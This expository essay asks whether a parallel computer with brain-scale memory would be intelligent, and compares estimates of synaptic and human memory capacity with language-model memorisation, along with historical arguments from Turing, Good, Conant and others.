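# Whether a parallel machine with brain-scale memory would be intelligent, and how its intelligence would differ from ours

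## The two claims and the terms they use

Suppose engineers built a computer with as much memory as a human brain, a great many parts that all worked at once as nerve cells do, and suitable programs. Would it be intelligent, and would its intelligence be like a person's? Researchers have argued about both questions since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and some have concluded that such a computer would be intelligent, but not in the way a person is.

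This argument leads to two claims. The *sufficiency claim* is that enough parallel hardware, brain-scale memory and suitable programs would produce learning, memory and understanding. The *difference claim* is that a machine's intelligence would differ in kind from human intelligence, above all in its drives. Both claims use ordinary words in fairly narrow senses.

### The basic terms

A *serial machine* carries out one operation at a time. A *parallel machine* has many processing units that work at the same time, which speeds up work that can be divided among them but not a task that can't be split. The brain is extremely parallel, and in the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good expected that a very intelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel" too.

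Engineers measure memory in *bits*. A light switch, which is either on or off, holds one bit. Two switches have four possible settings and hold two bits, and three switches have eight and hold three. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. By this definition, a wheel that clicks between three positions holds about 1.6 bits, and the computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000. *Brain-scale memory* means storage equal to the estimated capacity of a human brain, and the estimate depends heavily on the method used.

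A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for finding good answers without trying every possibility, and it can fail. For example, someone who has lost their keys might check yesterday's coat and the hall table instead of searching the whole house. This usually works, but not if the keys are somewhere unusual.

A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving more weight to some connections than to others, and passes on a result. A *parameter* is an adjustable number in the network, usually the strength of one connection. Training changes all the parameters a little at a time until the output comes close to what the trainers want. The program that finds faces in a phone's camera is usually a neural network. The design is loosely based on the brain, where nerve cells meet at junctions called *synapses*, whose strength changes with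 learning.

Lastly, a *goal* is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about. A system can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything. A thermostat's goal, for example, is a room at twenty degrees. A *drive* is a standing source of goals within a system. Hunger, for example, gives a person the goal of finding lunch today and again tomorrow, as well as longer-term goals such as earning a living. Drives in animals have a physical basis that experimenters can act on directly. The textbook chapter *The Brain and the Computer* describes how James Olds found in 1953 that current through a probe near a rat's hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, was so rewarding that rats would cross an electrified grid to get it. The same grid had stopped rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours from running to food.

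### The sufficiency claim

In premises, the claim runs as follows.

1. What a brain can do depends on its processing and on its stored information.
2. A parallel machine can match a brain in the amount of both.
3. Suitable programs can put that processing and that information to the same use.
4. So such a machine would learn, remember and understand.

The opening premise is that the material doesn't matter. Turing supported this with the example of Charles Babbage, who planned a digital computer in the nineteenth century that would have run on wheels and cards. All digital computers can compute the same things, given enough time and storage. Turing therefore considered it a superficial similarity that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, though people in his day often stressed it, and thought real similarities should be sought in how the two function. His argument shows that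 one physical feature is irrelevant, but not that a brain's abilities consist only of processing and storage, which critics have disputed. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave one chapter to the role of the body in intelligent behaviour and another to the way human needs shape a person's situation.

Engineers can assess premise 2 by counting bits and operations. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If a "suitable" program means any program that would make the machine understand, premise 3 is true by definition and uninformative. It is informative only if its defenders describe the programs, or at least a way of finding them.

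Turing posed an early form of the sufficiency claim as a question. He asked whether one particular computer, given adequate storage, more speed and an appropriate programme, could do well in the "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He thought a computer would be able to play the game well in about fifty years. The sufficiency claim is stronger than a yes to Turing's question, since a machine might play well without anyone agreeing that it understood what it typed.

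### The difference claim

The difference claim has a similar shape.

1. Needs, emotions and the experience of growing up shape human thinking.
2. A machine would lack these, or would have others.
3. So its intelligence would be of another kind.

Few people would dispute that needs and emotions matter to thinking. *The Brain and the Computer* cites 1939 experiments in which monkeys with damage to one region of the brain ate nuts and bolts as readily as raisins, and mixed up pleasure and fear in test situations. The monkeys could still act, but they had lost much of their ability to judge which things were worth acting on. The journalist Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, wrote that even the lowest species can live and reproduce without human instruction, while no computer could. By then the psychologist Ulric Neisser had listed three differences between human and machine thinking,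 in growth, emotion and the mixture of motives behind almost everything people do.

The step to "another kind" is less secure. A monk and a soldier have had different upbringings and learned to want different things, but nobody concludes that they have different kinds of intelligence. The claim holds only if needs and emotions affect what a thinker notices, what it remembers and when it stops looking, not just which subjects it thinks about. It must also account for designers who might try to build something like needs or a childhood into a machine.

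The two claims are compatible. A bat and a nightjar both catch moths in the half-dark, the bat by echo and the nightjar by sight. Similarly, a machine could learn, remember and understand while caring about none of the things that people care about. *The Brain and the Computer* asks whether there are "essential differences" that will keep machine intelligence below human levels. That wording conflates two issues, because an essential difference need not affect how much a machine can achieve. The claims conflict only if someone adds the premise that understanding requires human needs or a human body. Anyone who accepts that premise has to give up the sufficiency claim as it stands.

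### Conant's report of 1972

Donald Conant held a version of both claims in *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence* (1972), a report for Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. He expected a high-level artificial intelligence within a few decades. He put the brain's storage at perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> bits, against about 10<sup>12</sup> for the largest computer stores of the day. He noted that some computer components already ran up to a million times faster than the brain's, but that the brain handled more information per second because it is mainly parallel and computers were mainly serial. He thought computers would close the gaps in both storage and processing. If engineers could fit one bit into a cubic micron, a cube ten metres on a side would hold a million times his upper figure for the brain.

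His case also depended on the programs. "Synergy" in his title means behaviour of a whole system that nobody could predict from its parts taken separately, and he held that intelligence comes from organisation in this way. So the programs had to supply the organisation, and he argued that they must use heuristics at every level.

His reason is arithmetical. Suppose that a program describes things by ten yes-or-no properties, which can be combined in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways. A class of things, such as "cow", includes some of these combinations and excludes the rest, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible classes, a number with more than three hundred digits. A computer that did a hundred million operations a second for thirty billion years would perform only about 10<sup>26</sup>. No machine of any size could therefore check every possible class, even with only ten properties. More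 hardware cannot remove the need for short cuts, which is a good reason to mention programs in the sufficiency claim.

Conant also said what the programs should do, which avoids the empty reading of "suitable". They should rewrite parts of themselves, form hypotheses from observed frequencies, judge which lines of inquiry deserve the time, keep a record of important decisions and build a model of themselves. In a small example he sketched, a program receives pictures of the letters A and B, and a tone for each letter, all scrambled into one stream of bits. A number in its memory, which Conant called its "satisfaction", rises while an A is shown and falls while a B is shown. The program is meant to unscramble the stream by counting which things occur together, discover that sending the tone for A makes an A appear, and keep sending it.

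He reports running a modest experiment, and the rest of the report is a proposal. A program took in ten thousand pictures of a rectangle moving around an eleven-by-eleven grid of points, and counted how often each point agreed with the one in the middle. Adjacent points agreed with it 91 or 92 per cent of the time, diagonal neighbours 88 per cent, and points two steps away 83 or 84 per cent. A program could use figures like these to work out which points in a scrambled picture belong next to each other. This is a real result about learning from frequencies, but it is very far from understanding.

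Conant stressed the similarity between human drives and a program's goals. He wrote that human drives come from evolution, which favoured whatever helped survival. A program's broad goals would come from its programmers, and its tendency to satisfy them would give it "some similarity to our internal drives". The word "some" is a fair qualification, because the satisfaction number steers the program's behaviour much as hunger steers an animal's, but nothing happens to the program if the number falls. Conant also wanted to let an advanced machine examine and improve all of its own program except the segments that held its goals. No person can do that much with hunger or fear, but people do sometimes question what they want, which the machine could not do.

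Conant's version of the difference claim rests on memory and self-inspection, and hardly at all on drives. A person may recognise a friend at once yet be unable to describe the friend's face, because the details never reach conscious memory. In Conant's machine, the highest-level programs could access every part of memory. People need repetition or strong feeling to fix an obscure fact in memory, whereas the machine would need to store it only once and could erase it deliberately. The machine could also copy one of its own routines, improve the copy and replace the original with it. This account fits programs that people write line by line better than it fits neural networks, whose knowledge is spread across their parameters and hard to extract.

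### Three senses of "genuine"

People who disagree about whether such a machine would be *genuinely intelligent* often mean different things by the phrase. It can mean that the machine behaves as an intelligent being would when it answers questions, plans and solves problems. It can mean that this behaviour comes from the right inner organisation, something like a working model of the world rather than, say, a list of ready-made answers. Or it can mean that the machine has conscious experience, so that it feels like something to be the machine.

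The popular complaint that computers only imitate thought is mostly about inner organisation. As Marvin Minsky (1982) described it in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, most people agree that computers do things for which a person would have to think, but then say that the computer is merely obeying simple commands. The philosophers' term "strong" artificial intelligence is less precise. *The Mechanical Mind in History* uses it for a machine that "really instantiates mental states and processes", and mental states include both beliefs, which may be a matter of organisation, and pains, which surely involve experience.

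Conant initially treated consciousness separately from intelligence. He observed that nobody can directly test whether another being is conscious, and that people assume it of one another because they are built alike and behave alike. He then assumed that the intensity of consciousness is the amount of activity in a system's interacting information. He accepted that, on this assumption, a large computer would be conscious and so, to a slight degree, would a family or a nation. His case about learning does not depend on this assumption. The sufficiency claim does not mention experience either, so the objection that the machine would feel nothing counts against it only if understanding requires feeling, which would need a separate argument.

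Turing's test concerns only behaviour, and he saw a difficulty in it that bears on the difference claim. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a computer, but nobody would conclude that the man could not think. Turing asked whether a machine might similarly do something that should be called "thinking but which is very different from what a man does". He considered this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built to play the game satisfactorily. His reply leaves open what to say of a machine that fails because its thinking is too unlike ours to pass for human, and the imitation game is unsuitable for judging such a machine.

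## How much memory is brain-scale

Conant's estimate of the brain's memory, 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> bits, is one of many, and the highest estimate is more than ten million times the lowest. The estimates differ largely because people have estimated different things. Some counted the brain's synapses and multiplied by what each could hold. Others measured how much people remember, or worked out how much storage a computer would need to imitate a brain.

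The larger figures are easier to compare in bytes. A byte is eight bits. A megabyte is a million bytes, a gigabyte a thousand megabytes, a terabyte a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte a thousand terabytes.

### Counting synapses

Many experiments suggest that the brain keeps long-term memories in its synapses. In *Hostages*, the mathematician Mordecki (2026) estimates that a human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> of them. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives a range that starts lower, at 10<sup>13</sup>. If each synapse held a single bit, the total would equal Conant's. But a synapse can have more than two levels of strength, so it can hold more than one bit.

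Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many distinct strengths a synapse can have. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories of facts. Most of the synapses in the block were on *spines*, small knobs on the branches that carry signals into a nerve cell. Synapses on larger spines are generally stronger, so they used the volume of the spine's head as a measure of strength.

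The number of useful settings depends on how precisely the brain can set them. To measure this precision, Bartol and colleagues compared pairs of spines on the same branch that received signals from the same fibre. Both spines in a pair have had the same history, so a perfectly precise brain would make them the same size. In 17 pairs from three rats, the typical variation within a pair was only 8.3 per cent of the pair's average size. Spines that shared a fibre but sat on different branches matched no better than spines chosen at random.

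The largest spine head had sixty times the volume of the smallest. With a variation of 8.3 per cent, one spine head must be about 17 per cent larger than another for an observer to tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. About 26 steps of 17 per cent separate the smallest from the largest, because log 60 divided by log 1.17 is about 26. A synapse with 26 distinguishable strengths holds log<sub>2</sub> 26 bits, or about 4.7. At that rate, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses hold about 59 terabytes, and 10<sup>15</sup> hold about 590.

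The figure of 4.7 bits doesn't depend much on the details of the calculation. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted 288 spine heads from the same rat tissue into bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair. They needed 24 bins, with a margin of error of more than five either way. If synapses used all sizes equally often, 24 sizes would give 4.59 bits per synapse. The margin of error has little effect on this figure, since 19 sizes would give 4.2 bits and 29 would give 4.9. Some sizes were more common than others, which brings the figure for 24 sizes down to 4.1 bits.

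A wider survey, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023), gave a lower figure. It collected measurements from several mammals, including humans, and found an average of two to three bits in a spine's volume or surface area. At two bits each, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses hold 25 terabytes. Spine length held more, four to five bits, but it is doubtful whether length has much to do with memory. In the rat pairs, neck length did not match as head size did.

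The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so it matters more to the total than the number of bits in each. A more serious problem is that all these figures describe how much information someone with a microscope could read from a synapse, and the brain may not be able to use that much. Synapses often fail to pass a signal on. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse which responds to one signal in ten would have to average over about 1,300 signals to reach the precision they observed. At one signal a second, that takes about 22 minutes. A synapse may well have that long to adjust its size, but the brain can't read the size that precisely from a single signal.

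The brain may also store the same thing many times over. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* raises this as an objection to the whole method, since the existence of a great many synapses doesn't mean they all add to memory. On the other hand, a synapse can carry information in properties other than its strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* adds the choice of where a new synapse grows. If it could grow in any of a thousand places, its position would hold about ten bits, twice as much as its strength. The same paper distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what a network of nerve cells can store and reliably retrieve. The second quantity is the one that matters for memory, and researchers still lack a settled way to measure it. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in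 firing activities* (2026) reports that there was no framework for quantifying the information in a network's connections, and proposes one for a simple kind of memory network.

### Measuring what people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated the information in a normal adult's long-term memory from people's behavior rather than the brain's hardware. He based some estimates on how fast people take in and lose new material, and others on how much information they would need to do as well as they do on tasks that rely on memory. The results were all around 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 125 megabytes, about as much as a few dozen photographs on a phone.

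In one of his methods for converting memory test results into bits, Landauer imagined that the mind gives each picture it sees a random code, and recognises a picture if its code is already stored. Suppose that someone looks at a thousand pictures and later wrongly recognises one in ten new ones. A new picture's code must then have a one in ten chance of matching one of the thousand stored codes, so there must be about ten thousand possible codes, which takes 13.3 bits per picture. Landauer's own estimates were between 10 and 14 bits per item, and a large experiment by Brady and colleagues much later gave 13.8.

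A lifetime total of 10<sup>9</sup> bits is a very slow rate of learning, about 0.7 bits per second after forgetting, over seventy years of sixteen-hour days. The slow rate is less surprising given how little people remember of what they perceive. Few, for example, could say what they ate for breakfast a week ago.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good reached a similar size with a much rougher estimate. He wrote, without giving a derivation, that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. This limit is generous, since reaching it would take nearly 400 new statements every day for seventy years. At a hundred bits per statement, the total is again 10<sup>9</sup> bits. A hundred bits is too few to record most sentences word for word, but Good also observed that people often remember a passage's meaning but seldom its wording.

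These methods leave out much of what the brain stores. The picture test counts only what a person needs to tell old pictures from new ones, and anyone who can also describe a picture has stored more than that. Statements don't include skills such as riding a bicycle, or whatever the brain stores to see and walk. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (Hunter, 1988) responded to Landauer's figure, and Landauer replied in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), whose title makes clear that he did not offer 10<sup>9</sup> bits as the size of the brain's underlying machinery.

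With 4.7 bits in each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the brain has room for about 470,000 times as much as Landauer thought people remember. He speculated that this large ratio of hardware to stored material lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. If he was right, a machine with 125 megabytes of memory could hold everything a person has learned and still be unable to use it as a person does. But the ratio might instead reflect redundancy, or the skills that his tests didn't cover.

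### Describing or imitating a brain

An engineer who wanted to copy a brain would need to know which cells each synapse joins as well as how strong it is. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) addresses the storage needed to describe every synapse in a human brain, either by its connections alone or by its position and size as well. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells takes about 36 bits, so identifying the two that a synapse joins takes about 73. A list of connections for 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would therefore take between 0.9 and 9 petabytes. It would include every connection in the brain, whether or not it was related to anything the person had learned.

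A simulation also has to store numbers that change as it runs. Riguzzi (2006), in *Introduzione all'Intelligenza Artificiale*, describes Giorgio Buttazzo's estimate of the memory a simulation of the brain would need. Buttazzo assumed 10<sup>12</sup> nerve cells with a thousand synapses each, which makes 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. His number of cells is more than ten times too high, but his number of synapses is within the usual range. Computers commonly use four bytes to store a number with a decimal point, so the synapse strengths take four petabytes. He allowed another petabyte for the state of the cells and other variables, for a total of five.

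In *Programming a Parallel Computer*, Anderson, Allopenna and colleagues (2007) thought a much coarser imitation might be enough for what they called "a shoddy second-rate brain". They treated each group of about ten thousand nerve cells as a single unit with perhaps fifty stable states. A million of these units, each linked to fifty others, with a fifty-by-fifty table of numbers for each link, would need about 1.25 × 10<sup>11</sup> numbers. They allowed between 0.1 and 1 terabyte of memory, thousands of times less than Buttazzo's figure. This lower figure depends on their assumption that the brain computes with groups of cells and that the details inside each group can be left out.

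| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's memory tests | Learned material that people can show they remember | about 10<sup>9</sup> | 125 megabytes |
| Anderson and colleagues' coarse model | Connections between groups of nerve cells | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.1 to 1 terabyte |
| Synapses at 4.7 bits each | Distinguishable strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 59 to 590 terabytes |
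| Plain list of connections | Which two cells each synapse joins | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.9 to 9 petabytes |
| Buttazzo's simulation | Numbers that a computer would hold while imitating a brain | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 5 petabytes |

The sufficiency claim is about a machine with as much storage capacity as a brain, not one that knows as much as a person, so the synapse count is the most natural measure of brain-scale memory. But judging by the memory tests, a person may use very little of that capacity for anything that could be called knowledge.

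### The memory of machines

Storage on this scale is now ordinary. The largest computer stores of Conant's day held about 125 gigabytes, which now fits in a phone. Anyone can buy a twenty-terabyte hard disk. Three would be enough for the lower figure from the synapse count, and thirty for the higher one.

A disk only stores data for programs to read, whereas a synapse also helps determine what the brain does next. The closest thing to a synapse in a computer is a parameter in a neural network. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information the parameters of a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict text, can hold.

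A language model can get better at predicting a text by storing that particular text or by learning patterns, such as the rules of grammar, that help with any text. To measure storage alone, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 symbols, drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Because 2,048 is 2<sup>11</sup>, each symbol carries 11 bits and a whole sequence carries 704.

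After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the sequences using the model's predictions. If the model is certain of the next symbol, and right, that symbol needn't be written down, which saves 11 bits. If the model can only guess, nothing is saved. The total saving is the amount the model has memorised.

They did this with models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and with larger and larger sets of sequences. The amount memorised rose and then levelled off, however many sequences they added. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training doesn't always find the best possible settings, so the true limit may be somewhat higher.

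In these experiments, each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory. When Morris and colleagues used 32 bits instead, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Counting the bits a model occupies would therefore greatly overstate what it has memorised, much as counting synapses may overstate what a person remembers.

Other experiments have produced lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter when learning made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), very small models that had to memorise random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. So a parameter's capacity depends on what the model has to store and how the experimenter tests it, and 3.6 bits is near the top of the range.

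Mordecki puts the largest current networks at 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> parameters. A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters could memorise 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits (450 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 100 gigabytes at 0.8 bits per parameter. Both figures are extrapolations, since such a model is 50,000 times larger than the largest whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. They fit with an estimate by Lu and colleagues, also cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that a model would need about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

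By the synapse count, 450 gigabytes is 130 to 1,300 times too small to be brain-scale. By Landauer's tests, it is 3,600 times larger than a person's memory. The model can fill that space because its makers train it on so much text. Mordecki's figures are around 10<sup>13</sup> words or parts of words for a large model, compared with perhaps 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> words for a person by adulthood. The training text is usually far larger than the model's capacity, so the model has to condense or lose most of it.

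### Buttazzo's forecast

Buttazzo used his estimate of five petabytes to predict when an ordinary personal computer could simulate a network as complex as a human brain. He assumed that a PC's memory grows tenfold every four years, following the formula C = 10<sup>(year − 1966)/4</sup>, where C is the memory in bytes. The formula reaches five petabytes, or 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, in 2029.

This will almost certainly turn out to be wrong. The formula gives a petabyte for 2026, while an ordinary new PC has about 16 to 64 gigabytes of working memory. Even a PC with 64 gigabytes would need nearly 80,000 times as much to meet the forecast in three years. The formula also grows faster than Moore's law, on which Riguzzi says it rests. He takes the law to mean that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months, which gives a tenfold increase in five years, while the formula has one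 every four.

Buttazzo's estimate of the brain's memory had much less effect on the date. If he had used 59 terabytes, the lowest estimate based on 4.7 bits per synapse, his formula would have given 2021, only eight years earlier. No ordinary PC had that much working memory in 2021 either. When growth is exponential, even a large error in the target size moves the date by a few years, but an error in the growth rate can move it by decades.

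However, the forecast was about personal computers, and the sufficiency claim doesn't require the machine to be one. Five petabytes would fit on 250 of the twenty-terabyte disks, so anyone with enough money can now match the brain's storage capacity, although disks are far too slow to run Buttazzo's simulation.

### Equal storage and intelligence

Riguzzi presents the date as an answer to when a machine might become self-aware, though he calls such forecasts rash. The reasoning is that if the mind is only the working of the brain, a neural network as complex as a brain should have the same properties, including self-awareness. But the premise supports this only for a network that works as a brain does. Buttazzo calculated how many numbers such a network would contain, and a computer could fill the same five petabytes with random digits.

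Buttazzo's formula reaches Landauer's 125 megabytes in 1998, and PCs of about that date did have roughly that much memory. If Landauer was right, they could store as much as a person remembers, yet nobody thought they were intelligent. Equal storage was not enough because they lacked suitable programs, and in particular any effective way to find relevant information, which Good thought was much harder than storing it.

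Brain-scale memory also doesn't seem necessary for everything that people have taken as a sign of intelligence. Mordecki writes that few people now dispute that machines can pass Turing's test, and by his count they do so with at least a hundred times fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. These figures are evidence against the idea that a machine must match the brain synapse for synapse before it can hold a conversation. They don't settle whether the things these machines still do badly require the missing capacity.

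Counting bits can, however, rule out some machines. The Manchester computer of Turing's day had 165,000 bits of memory, so whatever its program, it could not have held even a thousandth of what Landauer thought an adult remembers. Lack of memory was a good reason in 1950 to doubt that any existing machine could think as people do, but it no longer is, unless the brain uses nearly all of its synapses' capacity.

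## What parallel hardware adds

The sufficiency claim requires parallel hardware as well as memory. But a serial machine with enough time and storage can compute anything a parallel machine can, because it can imitate the parallel machine one processor at a time. It carries out the first step of each processor in turn, keeping the new results separate from the old ones until all the processors have finished that step, and then starts on the second step. If the parallel machine has *p* processors and runs for *T* steps, the imitation takes at most about *pT* steps, plus some bookkeeping.

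The Connection Machine, which the company Thinking Machines built in the 1980s, had up to 65,536 processors. A serial machine with one equally fast processor would need at most about 65,536 seconds, or 18 hours, to reproduce one second of its work. David Waltz, a computer scientist at the company, argued for parallel machines in an essay in the *Daedalus* issue *Artificial Intelligence* (1988) because serial machines are slow, though he accepted that they can do the same computations. To simulate a network, a serial computer must go through every unit and every connection in turn, many times over, for a single calculation.

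How much slowness matters depends on what counts as intelligence. If each second takes the slow machine 18 hours, a ten-minute conversation would take fifteen months, though every reply would be the same. The slow machine is as intelligent as the fast one if intelligence is a matter of the right inner organisation. But if intelligence includes catching a ball or conversing at normal speed, parallel hardware may be a practical necessity.

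### Good's "ultraparallel" machine

Good expected an ultraparallel machine because he estimated that a fast serial one would be far too slow to match the brain. He thought large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But he put the number of nerve cells in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at about five billion. In the time the brain takes to update all of them, a serial machine that handled one cell per pulse would update a million. It would therefore be 5,000 times too slow, and would need 83 minutes to reproduce one second of the cortex's activity.

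Even the 83-minute figure assumes that one pulse is enough to update a cell. Each cell has thousands of synapses, and if the machine had to process them one by one, just a thousand per cell would raise the time to 58 days. Faster pulses have not closed the gap. Ordinary processors did not reach a billion pulses a second until about 2000, and today's run at a few billion.

Good saw a weakness in his own argument. Nerve cells are unreliable, and the brain probably compensates with redundancy, using many cells to do work that a few dependable ones could do. A computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain, so Good thought it "just possible" that a serial design would be enough. In his example, though, the serial machine would be enough only if 4,999 of every 5,000 updates were unnecessary.

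He also had an economic reason for preferring a parallel design: a machine wastes most of its components if only a few are active at any moment. Waltz later estimated that doubling the power of a serial computer usually more than doubled its price, because faster circuits needed exotic materials and elaborate cooling. Doubling the number of processors in a parallel machine could cost less than twice as much, since they share disks and power supplies. By his estimate, the Connection Machine did a given amount of computing for about a twentieth of the cost on a serial supercomputer.

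Connecting the parts was also difficult. Good suggested giving each artificial nerve cell a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two cells would be connected if their frequencies were close, and learning would consist of tuning them more exactly. The Connection Machine used wires. Waltz estimated that even with all its processors, it had about one twenty-millionth of the brain's processing power. He still thought hardware would probably be the easiest part of building an intelligent machine.

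### The hundred-step argument

Another argument for parallel processing, based on the brain's timing, goes back to Feldman and Ballard, who observed in 1982 that cognitive scientists had patterned almost all their models on serial computers. A nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must do this in about a hundred successive steps. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* calls this the hundred-step rule and adds that the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were much less general. To achieve so much in so few steps, the brain must carry out a great many operations at once during each step.

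The same timing limits one nerve cell to sending another a few bits at most in one signal. That is too little for anything as complicated as a sentence, so most of the knowledge has to be in the pattern of connections. This is why researchers call models of this kind *connectionist*.

This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to machines, because a processor that carries out a billion steps a second gets through a million in a millisecond and so can run long chains of steps that the brain can't. The argument does show that recognition can be divided up. If a brain recognises a face in a hundred steps, then there is at least one way to recognise faces in which most of the work doesn't have to wait for earlier results, and a parallel machine could use it.

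### Recall from a partial cue

Good also thought that a machine would probably have to be ultraparallel to retrieve stored information easily. An ordinary computer finds an item by its address. Hopfield, in *Memory*, compares this to a library 100,000 storeys high with one book on each floor, where a reader has to know the floor number. In human memory, by contrast, a person's name, telephone number or an experience we shared with them can bring back the rest of what we remember about them.

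The physicist John Hopfield described a network that recalls things this way, and a version with eight units is small enough to work through by hand. Each unit is either on or off. The network must store two memories, A and B, and then recover A from a cue in which unit 1 is wrong.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory A | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
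| Memory B | on | off | on | off | on | off | on | off |
| Cue | off | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |

Storing the memories means setting the strengths of the connections. The strength of the connection between two units is the number of memories in which they have the same setting minus the number in which they differ. Units 1 and 3 match in both memories, so their connection has strength 2. Unit 1 differs from units 6 and 8 in both, so those two connections have strength −2. It matches each of the other four units in one memory but not in the other, so those connections have strength 0.

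To recall a memory, the network starts from the cue and updates its units in any order. A unit's input is the total strength of its connections to units that are on, minus the total for units that are off. The unit turns on if its input is positive and off if it is negative. Unit 1 gets an input of 2 from unit 3, which is on. Units 6 and 8 are off, and subtracting −2 for each adds another 4. The total is 6, so unit 1 turns on. The other seven units already match their inputs, so they don't change, and the network has recovered A.

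Hopfield compared this to rain running downhill. A drop that lands anywhere in a valley ends up at the bottom, and in the same way a cue that is close to a memory turns into that memory. The network has a quantity that corresponds to height. To calculate it, we count "on" as 1 and "off" as −1, multiply each connection's strength by the settings of its two units, add up the results for all pairs and reverse the sign. This gives −12 for the cue and −24 for A. A unit that changes its setting always lowers the total, so the network must eventually settle. It sometimes settles in the wrong place. In this example, the exact reverse of A has the same height as A, although nobody stored it.

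For a larger case, Hopfield imagined 1,000 students, each with a switch and a meter wired to many of the others. Each student occasionally sets the switch as the meter indicates. The switches have about 10<sup>300</sup> possible combinations, but the system soon settles into one of about 100, which are its memories. Setting any 50 switches to match a memory brings back the rest of it. If a student falls asleep, the memory loses only one of its 1,000 bits. No student needs to know what the memories are. The philosopher John Searle later used a similar example, a gym full of people, to argue that such a network understands nothing.

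A hundred memories of 1,000 bits each come to 100,000 bits. If every student had a connection to every other, there would be about 500,000 connections, so the network could retrieve about 0.2 bits per connection. By the rule in the example, a connection could have any of 101 strengths after the network had stored 100 memories. Someone with a good instrument might read several bits from that strength. The synapse count may likewise overstate human memory, because measuring a connection's strength can yield more bits than the network can retrieve.

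The network can complete a memory from a fragment because of how it stores memories, not because its hardware is parallel. Its units update at random moments, so a single computer that updated them one at a time in random order would reach the same sort of result. With 1,000 units, it would have about a million connections to add up each round, which takes a modern PC a fraction of a second. Parallel hardware becomes important when the network has billions of units and the answer is needed quickly.

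### Memory-based reasoning

Waltz and his colleague Craig Stanfill tried a more literal kind of parallel recall on the Connection Machine. They gave each processor one past case, which in a medical database might be a patient's symptoms, characteristics and diagnosis. When a new patient arrives, the machine broadcasts the symptoms to every processor at once. Each processor works out how close its case is to the new one, and the machine proposes the diagnosis that the closest cases received. Stanfill and Waltz called this *memory-based reasoning*.

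Most of the difficulty is deciding what counts as close. Suppose nearly every patient in the database has a cough, whatever is wrong with them, while a certain rash occurs almost only with measles. Two patients who share the rash are then much more alike, for diagnosis, than two who share the cough. The machine has to discover this by checking how often each symptom occurs with each diagnosis across all the cases.

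Parallel hardware suits this method well because the processors can compare their cases without waiting for each other. Only the last stage, finding the closest case, has to be done in steps. The processors can compare scores in pairs and send the winners to another round, as in a tennis tournament. With 65,536 cases, this takes 16 rounds, because 65,536 is 2<sup>16</sup>. A serial machine would need 65,535 comparisons to find the closest case, in addition to calculating every score by itself.

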